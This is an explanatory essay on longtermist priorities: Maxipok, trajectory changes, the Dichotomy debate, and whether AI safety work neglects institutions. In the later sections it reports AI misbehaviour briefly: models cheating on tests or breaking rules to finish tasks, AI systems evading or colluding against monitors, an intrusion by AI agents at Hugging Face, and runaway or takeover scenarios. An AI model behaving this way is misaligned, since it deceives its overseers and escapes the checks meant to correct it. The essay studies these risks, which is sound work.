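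Bostrom therefore proposed Maxipok, the rule of maximizing the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He presented it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and accepted that there are other moral goals. Only a drastic loss counts as an existential catastrophe, so a future that is permanently 5% worse than it could have been is still an OK outcome, and Maxipok gives no reason to prevent the loss.

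In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) pointed out that the enormous numbers support anything that improves the future permanently, even if it has nothing to do with survival. He called such improvements trajectory changes. One of his examples of a lasting change is the US Constitution, which its framers could easily have written differently and which is now hard to amend. Preventing extinction matters more than slightly improving a constitution, but improving the constitution may still be the better use of someone's time if it is much easier.

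Bostrom replied by email that philosophers could keep weakening the principle until it became "do what is best", and so reach "perfect sterility". But he agreed that the concept of existential risk is less useful if likely futures vary continuously from bad to good. He thought extinction was fairly clear-cut. He also mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilizations would eventually "asymptote to the optimal track", meaning that they would come ever closer to the best possible path.

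### Existential and trajectory impact

In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi argue that Maxipok can lead people to make the future worse. They compare an action, x, with a baseline, b, in which someone wastes the time or money they could have used. P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. If a catastrophe leaves a future worth zero, the expected value of the future is P times K, and the action changes it by:

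(P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)

The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if we avoid catastrophe.

Their main example is set in a world where small terrorist groups could use biological weapons to kill everyone. Governments can form a strong world government, which would reduce this century's risk of extinction from 1% to 0%. But it would also permanently lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at all times. If there are no other risks and the future without a world government is worth 1, the sum is:

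(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

Maxipok recommends the world government because it removes the risk, but the value lost is five times the value gained. The loss would equal the gain if the policy made the future only 1% less valuable.

The result depends heavily on the size of the risk. If the risk were 20% instead of 1%, the same government would produce a net gain of 0.15. MIRI's research leaders put the risk from AI above 90%. Anyone who agrees should accept a policy that removes the risk even if the policy halves the value of the future, whether or not Maxipok is right in general.

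The example also includes only one century of risk. If terrorists posed the same 1% risk every century and only a world government could stop them, the chance of surviving six centuries without one would be about 94%. A world government that achieved 95% of full value would then be slightly better. MacAskill and Assadi's example works best if people could find another defense within a few centuries.

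### How Dichotomy would support Maxipok

A 5% loss of this kind could not happen if Dichotomy were true. MacAskill and Assadi define Dichotomy as the claim that the difference our civilization makes to the value of the universe will almost certainly be either close to zero or very large, and that nothing we do can produce a future outside those two clusters.

If every good future were worth at least 99% of the best one, improving a good future could add at most 1% of the best future's value, whereas cutting the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10% would add about 10%. The actions that did the most good would then nearly always be among those that did the most to prevent catastrophe, which is roughly how MacAskill and Assadi restate Maxipok.

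There are three serious arguments for the claim, though it may seem easy to refute because a permanent dictator could apparently make the world anything from dreadful to wonderful.

### Convergence

Any civilization that is good enough might gradually become nearly as good as possible. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures objects that come close enough. For example, a civilization that would otherwise achieve 1% of the possible value might learn from its mistakes and eventually achieve 90%.

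They reply that a dictator could learn what is right and not care, or could avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Ordinary people could also be wrong about what is good, or be bound by earlier generations' decisions.

Growing wealth might still push people toward doing good. Suppose each extra dollar people spend on themselves gives them less satisfaction than the last, while each extra dollar they spend on moral causes is as satisfying as the one before. Someone might spend their first million dollars on themselves and everything after that on moral causes. With a billion dollars, they would give away 99.9%, even though they started out fairly selfish. In a very rich future, nearly all resources might therefore go to whatever people think is right.

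But some selfish desires have no natural limit. A person might collect star systems as a hobby, or want to live as long as physics allows. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. Generous people can also be wrong about what is good, and might spend a galaxy's resources on temples to their god.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that people who want to do whatever turns out to be right may come to agree as they share evidence and arguments, but people who have already decided what they want may never agree, however much they learn. For example, one might care only about chickens and another only about cows. Convergence therefore depends partly on how many people hold their moral views tentatively, and a dictator might not be among them.

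### Bounded value

The value of the future could have an upper limit. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people on a restored Earth or beyond it, with little suffering among animals or artificial minds. Few people would give this up for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. That suggests the common-sense utopia already has a large share of the value of the best possible future.

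One way to model the value of the future is to have it level off as total wellbeing rises. On one standard curve, a civilization with 3 units of wellbeing gets 99.5% of the maximum value, and one with 30 units gets almost exactly 100%. Most surviving civilizations might therefore get close to the maximum.

The limit has to be in a fairly narrow range. If it is too high, most surviving civilizations will fall far short of it. If it is so low that we are already near it, a long future can add little value.

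Another problem is what the limit applies to. If it applies to the whole universe, the value of what we do depends on how many happy aliens there are, which seems absurd. If there are many, humanity can change the total only slightly, and a small enough piece of any smooth curve is almost straight. Doubling the good we do would then roughly double its value, as if there were no limit.

Suffering is the biggest problem for this argument. A hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad, so badness may have no limit even if goodness does. Our civilization could reach roughly 10 billion trillion star systems. If a happy future for one of them is close to the maximum, filling them all with suffering would be more than 10 billion trillion times as bad as the best future is good. Even a minuscule chance of that would make human survival bad on average, and the theory would imply that we should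 choose extinction instead of following Maxipok.

A defender of bounded value could say that there is a limit to how bad the future can be, as well as how good. But MacAskill and finm (the username of researcher Fin Moorhouse) object in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025) that people who accepted such a limit would, in an already terrible world, risk astronomical amounts of extra suffering for a small chance of a little happiness. MacAskill and finm identify a few versions of bounded value that would make a near-best future easy to reach, but consider them implausible.

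### The extremity of the best uses

The best way to use resources might be vastly better than nearly any other. MacAskill and Assadi call the hypothetical best product "valorium". If happiness is all that matters, valorium would be whatever kind of mind gets the most happiness from each unit of energy. If the best use is that much better, a civilization that makes anything else would be worth almost nothing compared with one that makes valorium. That could be true even of a rich, free society that has cured every disease.

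They define the claim as meaning, roughly, that ordinary good uses of resources produce on average less than a thousandth as much value as the best uses. The best uses have to be compared with things future people are likely to make. The fact that most possible arrangements of matter are worthless is not enough to establish the claim, because people aim for particular results. General Motors makes cars even though most possible arrangements of metal are not cars.

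There is some evidence that the best experiences are far better than the rest. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But twice as intense is still far less than a thousand times as intense. Studies also show that perceived brightness or loudness rises much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may behave similarly.

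MacAskill and Assadi imagine a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of a person's life and three days of the best experience any being could have, followed by almost ten years of neutral experience. The three days would be worth more if the best possible experience were more than about 1,200 times as good as those moments. Most people would probably choose the ten years, or at least hesitate. However, we may be poor judges of pleasures no human brain can produce, since we did not evolve to be as happy as possible. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided about the claim, which seems right given how little evidence there is.

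### Divided resources and uncertain theories

Even if valorium exists, different groups may divide the future's resources. If people who want to produce valorium control 30% of the reachable star systems and everyone else produces almost nothing of value, the future will be worth about 30% of the best one. With a different division it could be worth 5% or 80%. MacAskill and Assadi argue that people could influence this division, for example by slightly increasing the share held by groups with better values when space settlement begins. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution*, a personal essay, similarly predicts middling values because the future, like the present, will probably be a compromise among many parties.

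A forum reader objected that dividing resources among very many groups could restore Dichotomy. Suppose each group has an independent 30% chance of using its share perfectly and otherwise wastes it. With four equal groups, the future could easily be worth 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the best. With a million groups, it would almost certainly be worth between 29.9% and 30.1%. Possible futures would then cluster around 0% and 30%, and surviving until the division would matter most.

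This is a good objection to the claim that division always spreads out the possible values. But it works only if the groups are independent, and groups that share a history, a legal system or the same few AI models would not be. If better moral education or fairer rules raised every group's chance from 30% to 35%, the whole upper cluster would move, and dichotomy requires that nothing we do can move it.

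MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument is that we should be uncertain about all of this. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to a theory on which the future is worth either 0 or 100, and a 50% chance to one on which it could be worth anything in between. Averaging the two leaves a lot of probability in the middle.

However, the stakes might be higher if Dichotomy is true. If the first theory's good futures were worth 100,000 instead of 100, every future on the second theory would be worth close to zero by comparison, and the average would look dichotomous again. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this reasoning has no stopping point, because someone can always propose a theory with stakes 100 times higher, and it will dominate the calculation unless it is at least 100 times less likely. They conclude that we should distrust this way of comparing theories. But they admit there is no agreed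 alternative, so the argument from uncertainty is weaker than the argument from divided resources.

### Surviving and flourishing

If good futures differ a lot in value, improving them could matter more than making sure we get one. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) uses a simple model with two factors. Surviving is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and Flourishing is the expected value of the future if we avoid it, as a share of the best we could feasibly achieve. He and Moorhouse measure these shares by comparing futures with gambles, so a future is worth 10% of the best if having it for certain is as good as a 10% chance of the best and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years.

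MacAskill's illustrative numbers, which are close to his own views, are 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing. Multiplying them gives an expected value of 8%. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would add as much expected value as making survival certain.

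He adds that a world that only just avoids catastrophe is more likely to be badly coordinated or vulnerable, so its future may be worse than average. This matters for a mixed transition because damaged institutions could lower both factors.

The 36-fold difference is between completely solving one problem and completely solving the other, and nobody knows how to solve either. MacAskill thinks the best argument against his view is that Flourishing is hard to improve, and he claims only that the two problems are of roughly similar priority.

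Carl Shulman raised a deeper objection in the discussion of MacAskill and Moorhouse's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a near-best future is hard to reach partly because a future's value is the product of many factors, such as how people treat digital minds and how they divide up space. If there are ten factors and we get each one half right, the future will be worth about 0.1% of the best, and perfecting one factor will raise that only to 0.2%. In a world where people would converge on the best future if nothing went wrong, preventing a disaster could gain nearly all of that future's value. Shulman therefore thinks protecting worlds of that kind is more valuable.

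MacAskill replied that it depends on the number of factors. With five factors instead of ten, the future would be worth about 3%, and perfecting one would raise it to 6%. The gain would be even larger if people had already got the other four right. He agrees with Shulman that worlds where people can converge deserve more attention, but he thinks better decisions could also do a lot of good in those worlds.

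### Why lock-in matters

Trajectory impact is large only if the change lasts. In the world-government example, suppose later generations might overthrow the government after a few centuries and repair all the damage. Those centuries would be a negligible part of a billion years. The expected loss is then 5% multiplied by the chance that the damage is permanent, so the government is the worse option only if that chance is above 20%.

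MacAskill and Assadi use "lock-in" to mean that a civilization enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. They think lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction, and describe two ways lock-in could happen.

AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely. Human officials die, and their successors may have different goals, but an AI system can store copies of itself in many places and compare its current goals with the original ones. Or groups could divide up space and keep what they get. Star systems may be easy to defend because they are so far apart. If so, whoever settles one first could hold it permanently, even against a much richer attacker.

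Short-lived power could then have permanent effects. A dictator who is secure for only ten years might use them to gain another 20, and use AI developed in that time to stay in power forever. Similarly, the courts of early modern Europe eventually stopped trying witches, but they might never have done so if somebody could have locked in the law of 1600. A long mixed transition could therefore do permanent damage if lock-in came before people had repaired their institutions.

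Skeptics reply that almost every effect fades eventually. One of Beckstead's readers pointed out that the politics of Old Kingdom Egypt hardly matters now, and that a tyranny nobody could ever escape would already count as an existential catastrophe. The comparison with Egypt is weak, because no pharaoh had an official who could live forever and never change his mind. But an AI official like that might be harder to build than it sounds, because an AI that keeps learning could come to read its constitution differently even if nobody altered the text.

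Even if the skeptics were right, that wouldn't support Maxipok. It would support a rule of preventing the extinction of the civilization that humans began, because only extinction would have permanent effects. That rule would give people little reason to work on alignment, since an AI that killed everyone and carried on by itself would not count as ending that civilization.

### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

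Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, objects that MacAskill and Assadi have replaced Maxipok with something much stronger. Cotton-Barratt argues that a rule of thumb is useful if it leads to better decisions than the other rules people might follow, though it is neither true nor false, and that one bad result in an imagined world doesn't show it is a poor rule. Cotton-Barratt also thinks that showing better actions exist is not enough to discard a rule, because people need practical guidance for finding those actions.

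He suggests that a weaker form of Dichotomy might be enough. Most lock-ins that would predictably make the future worse may leave it with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had. They would then be existential catastrophes, which anyone following Maxipok would already be trying to prevent. He allows for exceptions, such as a universe divided equally between a civilization that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

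Part of this dispute is about what counts as a catastrophe. A future worth 9% of the best would be a catastrophe by Cotton-Barratt's standard, but MacAskill might say we had survived and failed to flourish. They could still agree on how bad that future would be and how hard to work to prevent it. But they would disagree about a permanent loss of 5% or 30%. A 5% loss is clearly not drastic, and people could debate whether a 30% loss is. Whether losses of that size are common is an empirical question, and nobody has good evidence about it.

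Maxipok may also be easier for governments to agree on. Another forum reader argued that the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do things that could end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or decision procedures to make permanent. They might still agree to make nothing permanent yet. For example, two governments that want opposite things from space can both sign a temporary ban on claiming it if each fears that the other would claim it first.

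## Does thinking in two outcomes misdirect alignment work?

Some critics think AI safety researchers have put too much effort into alignment and too little into the governments, courts and economies that will have to live with AI even if it does what people ask. They blame the assumption that AI will bring either a catastrophe or something close to utopia, which makes preventing the catastrophe the obvious priority. These critics are making three claims: that researchers think in two outcomes, that this affects what they work on, and that other work would do more good. Some of these claims could be true without the others. Researchers might neglect institutions, for example, simply because most of them trained as computer scientists.

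### What researchers expect

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked people who had published at leading AI conferences to imagine AI that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100% of probability among five long-run effects on humanity. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the results from 2,704 answers.

| Long-run effect | Mean | Median |
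|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 23% | 10% |
| Mostly good | 29% | 25% |
| Roughly neutral | 21% | 20% |
| Mostly bad | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 9% | 5% |

On average, respondents gave the three middle outcomes 68% of the probability. Some may have expected only extremes, but that group can't have been very large. If more than about 36% of respondents had given the two extremes a combined probability of 90% or more, the average for the extremes would have been higher than 32%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 64% of respondents to the same survey gave some probability to both extremes. So most AI researchers take the extremes seriously but don't expect only extremes.

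The way a question is asked may affect the answers. Respondents asked for the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, gave an average of 16%, higher than the 9% for all extremely bad outcomes. Some respondents may not consider a loss of power extremely bad. People may also give catastrophe more weight when they aren't asked about the alternatives. If so, a field that mostly discusses the probability of doom would look more committed to two outcomes than it is.

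These respondents were AI researchers in general, but the criticism is aimed at people who work on safety, who are probably more worried. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes one group of forecasters as holding views that are fairly common in AI safety. Three quarters of that group put the chance of extremely bad outcomes above 10%, whereas only 38% of the researchers in the 2023 survey put it at 10% or more.

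In February 2026, 59 people prominent in work on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Nobody asked them how good they expected the future to be if humanity avoided both. Someone who expects utopia and someone who expects centuries of muddle could both have answered 25%. But the group leaned towards doing more to improve the futures in which humanity survives, which would make little sense if they thought survival almost guaranteed an excellent future.

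More recent estimates of near-term harm also range widely. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to estimate how severe the harm from each of 24 AI risks would be by 2030. The experts answered in three rounds and could revise their answers after reading one another's anonymous reasons. On average, they put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming governments and companies take no new precautions. The average was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, 18% for concentration of power and about 13% for false information. The experts also gave substantial probability to harms short of catastrophe.

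But "catastrophic" had a much lower threshold than "existential." It meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses (as Hurricane Katrina caused), or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

### Casper and Byrnes

Casper argues that the AI safety field does think in two outcomes and that this has distorted its work. He says people in the field constantly ask one another about their timelines because they assume both that AI's arrival will be either apocalyptic or messianic and that our fate will be out of our hands after some point. He instead expects AI safety to be an endless institutional struggle.

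He thinks alignment is enough for safety only if the combined effects of many systems don't cause a catastrophe and the people who control AI are reliably kind and responsible. He compares AI to nuclear technology. Reactors nearly always produce power when operators want it, and bombs destroy cities when governments want that, so the technical problem is virtually solved, but we are still in danger of nuclear war for institutional reasons. Better alignment could even increase the danger from AI by speeding up its development and making it more useful to people who want to do harm.

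Casper gives two explanations for the emphasis on alignment. Most people in the field learned to solve well-defined technical problems, so they look for problems of that kind. The emphasis also benefits AI companies, because if alignment is the main problem, the companies that solve it can go on to earn trillions of dollars and rival the power of democratic governments. He would rather the field prioritized building government capacity, making developers transparent and accountable, and preparing for disasters.

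Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, replied that hardly anyone in the field thinks alignment is enough. MIRI had left technical alignment for governance. He thought Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, probably spent as much on governance and outreach as on technical work. He guessed that 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, steered people towards the two kinds of work about equally. Casper answered that most people who work on interpreting AI, overseeing it or detecting its deception act as if alignment were enough. Byrnes called this circular, since people chosen because they do technical work will be doing technical work. A person's job is weak evidence of what they think matters. Another commenter, for example, did technical research because it suited his skills but gave almost all his donations to governance.

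They also disagree about whether more alignment research is necessary. Casper thinks we are more likely than not already good enough at alignment. Byrnes expects future AI to be much harder to align. He argues that without a solution, more and more people will learn a profitable way to build powerful minds that don't care whether humans live or die. He compares alignment research to the invention of biosafety level 4, the strictest standard for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. Inventing it wasn't a waste of time, he argues, even though some laboratories don't use it when they should. He thinks some people should make the equipment cheaper and easier to use while others persuade laboratories to adopt it.

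Byrnes is more convincing on this part of the argument. A nuclear warhead has no goals, so the comparison leaves out the danger that first motivated alignment research. The intrusion by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face also makes it hard to believe that alignment is already good enough. But Casper explained that he was writing mainly for the leading AI companies and their allies, and most of Byrnes's examples came from outside those companies. Byrnes himself suggested that Amodei might be a reasonable target for Casper's argument.

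### Where the money and effort go

Funding figures are too poor to settle the dispute. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a list of funders updated in November 2026, warns that its numbers are often best guesses and that some money may appear twice. Longterm Wiki, a website that uses AI to check its facts, cites an estimate that Open Philanthropy gave $28 million to technical AI safety in 2024, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. If so, about $19 million paid for tests of AI systems, which both regulators and alignment researchers can use. The estimate doesn't cover governance grants, so it can't confirm Byrnes's guess.

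The evidence is better on what leading figures would change. The people who estimated existential risk in February 2026 could each choose up to three of 14 kinds of work that most deserved significantly more resources. They chose advocacy and policy most often. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth. Asked about particular dangers, 43 of the 59 wanted more effort to stop people from using AI to seize power. As a group, they leaned slightly towards less effort on takeover by misaligned AI, mostly because of those who expected human-level AI after 2032.

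These answers suggest that prominent people in the field care about institutions, as Byrnes said. But since the question was about changes to present spending, the answers also fit Casper's view that technical work already gets a large share. The group was not very representative. One critic objected that the organizers had invited people with similar views and had recommended that they read memos about AI-enabled seizures of power. An organizer replied that many participants had probably answered before reading the memos.

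### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

A related complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI already causes. According to *Big bang, low bar*, the editors of *Nature* made it in 2023, when they told people to stop talking about a future doomsday.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated AI's ability to cause catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, and benefits. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each was and how much it would matter.

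Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had read. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

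This is good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about both dangers at once. It is much weaker evidence about researchers and funders, because a foundation has to divide its money between the two dangers, while a reader can rate both nine out of ten.

Talk of extinction may still be a poor way to win support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes message tests with 1,063 people. Messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, while messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Campaigners who mainly want to prevent extinction might therefore win more support by talking about unemployment.

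It is less clear whether such talk narrows governments' choices. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that it does in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025). They compared MIRI's *The Problem* with a manifesto for faster technological progress by the investor Marc Andreessen and a statement from a research institute that studies AI's harm to marginalized communities. They think people who fear extinction push governments towards centralized control, Andreessen's side rejects regulation, and some critics of present harms see reform as futile. But they analyzed only one text from each camp and did not trace any text's influence on a law, so their study is better evidence of what each camp wants than of what governments do.

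### Restricting AI or spreading it

Preventing one disaster can make another more likely. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak describes this as a conflict between control and distribution. If only governments and trusted companies can use the best models, terrorists will find it harder to misuse them, but those governments and companies will gain power over everyone else. If everyone can use them, power will be spread more evenly, but more people will have the means to attack. Someone who thinks about only one of these dangers may not notice that reducing it can increase the other.

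Barak would strike a different balance for each danger. In computer security, he expects AI to help defenders more than attackers because it can do tedious maintenance that hospitals and city halls can't afford, so he wants to spread it at least as much as restrict it. He is less sure about biological weapons. Since freely available models keep improving, he thinks a model's refusal to answer dangerous questions can only give people time to develop better defenses, such as faster vaccines.

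He also relies on catching people who misuse AI. A North Korean intelligence officer loses nothing if an American model refuses to help, but may not risk asking when the question could expose the whole plan. However, a company can catch the officer only by examining what people do with its models, which weakens privacy, a strong protection against totalitarian government. Barak would let only AI monitors see the records, with strict rules on what they may report and how long the company keeps the data. Somebody would have to enforce those rules against companies and governments, so even this technical remedy depends on working institutions.

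Barak also argues that restricting strong models to internal or government use doesn't make them safe, because fewer outsiders can notice when something goes wrong. He works at OpenAI, which earns money from wide access to its models, though he says his opinions are his own. Anyone who accepts his argument has a reason to do technical safety work, because companies can't safely sell AI to everyone unless people can trust it.

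### Planning without a forecast

Governments have the same difficulty choosing what to prepare for. They usually rank dangers by likelihood and impact. Pandemic influenza topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate a disease that people could spread without having symptoms, as happened with COVID-19. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments work out what they would need to be able to do in many different crises, without estimating how likely each one is.

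They collected scenarios for loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. To keep the list varied, they chose three yes-or-no features for each type, such as whether anyone intended the outcome, and sought a scenario for each of the eight combinations. By comparison, 12 of the 15 national scenarios that American emergency planners drew up in the 2000s involved terrorism.

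The team then listed 65 capabilities, each consisting of an action and a target, such as cutting off the computing power of a runaway AI system. For each scenario, they judged whether a capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also rated how much it would help and how much harm it might do. A government might use these ratings to favor capabilities that help in many scenarios without severe side effects, or to favor only those that would change how the crisis ended.

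Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highly under almost every rule. If that holds up, governments could start on both before agreeing on which risks to take most seriously. Coordination seems to help in most crises but rarely to end them. Institutional mobilization was a decisive measure in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for cutting off AI systems already in use.

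Governments also seem less ready for loss of control and concentration of power than for biological attacks and cyberattacks, where existing agencies could do more. Mengesha and colleagues put the gap between what a government would need and what it could improvise at 62% for loss of control, 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated were indispensable, so a government that had most of them might still fail.

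These results are only illustrative, because the team did the ratings themselves and covered just 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. They also preferred scenarios with a clear trigger or tangible harm. That leaves out much of what makes a mixed transition difficult, since a court backlog or a slow loss of bargaining power has no single moment that prompts an emergency response. In one scenario, about winning the race to AGI, no capability was indispensable. Mengesha and colleagues say this could mean that their list has a gap, or that emergency response is the wrong tool here.

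Governments could take two inexpensive precautions. They could decide in advance which body will lead the response to each type of crisis, and check that this body has good contacts with AI companies and allied regulators. Officials built similar networks during the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19, but it would have been better to have them beforehand.

### If alignment is easy or hard

The value of most safety work depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. The table compares four kinds of work.

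| Work | If alignment is easy | If alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment | Extra research adds little, and obedient AI may serve bad people | Essential for any lasting use of very capable AI, but may fail |
| Monitoring | Catches people who misuse AI | Gives warning and buys time, unless AI systems learn to evade it |
| Institutional capacity | Helps decide whom obedient AI serves | Makes it possible to enforce a slowdown or shut systems down |
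| Economic policy | Protects people whose work loses its value | Does little against a takeover, but may reduce panic and political turmoil before one |

Monitoring may depend on alignment. Barak thinks present AI has "bounded misalignment", meaning that a model's failures are still related to its task. It may cheat on a test or break a rule to finish a job, but it doesn't pretend to work while pursuing an unrelated plan. If he is right, one AI system can monitor another, and adding monitors makes failures easier to catch, but more monitors would not help if the systems shared a hidden plan.

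Small differences in alignment could also grow as AI helps to build its successors. Barak doubts that misalignment will stay constant through this process. In an invented example, misalignment that falls by 10% each generation drops to about an eighth of its original level after 20 generations, while misalignment that rises by 10% grows to nearly seven times that level. This is one of the better reasons to think in two outcomes, since two futures that begin almost alike can end very far apart. But it applies only if misalignment keeps falling or keeps rising, and people who notice it rising might still be able to stop and correct it.

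Work that helps in every case isn't necessarily the best choice. Suppose, with invented figures, that a year of alignment research is worth 10 units if alignment is hard and 1 if it is easy, while a year of work on institutions is worth 3 if alignment is hard and 4 if it is easy. Work on institutions is safer, because it is worth at least 3 either way. But alignment research does more good on average if there is more than a 30% chance that alignment is hard. Planning without probabilities avoids false confidence, but it can't settle this kind of choice.

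These figures also rest on the assumption that the two kinds of work are independent. They may not be, because Hammond argues that AI could weaken governments before the most dangerous systems arrive, and even a perfect alignment technique is of little use if nobody can make developers adopt it.

### The case for a narrow focus

The best reason to concentrate on existential catastrophe is that nobody can repair one. A tribunal that falls years behind can hire more staff, and a country that handles unemployment badly can elect a new government. If people can fix nearly every other mistake later, it makes sense to work first on preventing the one they can't. This argument is stronger if Dichotomy is true, but it doesn't depend on it. It applies to a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove as well as to misaligned AI.

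Neglect is another reason. Societies already employ huge numbers of people to run courts, teach children and help the unemployed, and voters complain when these services fail. Adding 100 people to a field of 1,000 increases it by 10%, while adding them to a field of 100,000 increases it by 0.1%. In the 2023 survey, 70% of AI researchers wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, but only 31% thought it more valuable to work on the alignment problem now than on other problems in AI.

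People who prioritize neglected problems don't always favor work on misaligned AI, either. One respondent to the 2026 survey wanted the field to spend less on AI-enabled bioterrorism, because national security agencies would probably deal with it, and more on preventing an authoritarian state, because those agencies were more likely to cause one.

A narrow focus also gives people a clearer goal. Nearly everyone agrees that human extinction would be terrible, but people disagree about how an economy should share its gains or how powerful a regulator should be. A shared goal also makes weak projects easier to reject. Considering every risk at once can leave people with little guidance on what to work on. The five risks that experts in Saeri and colleagues' study judged most severe had average scores between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, which are too close to help a researcher choose among them.

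But people with a clear goal still have to choose how to pursue it. MIRI has focused on preventing extinction for years, and it has moved from technical alignment to governance.
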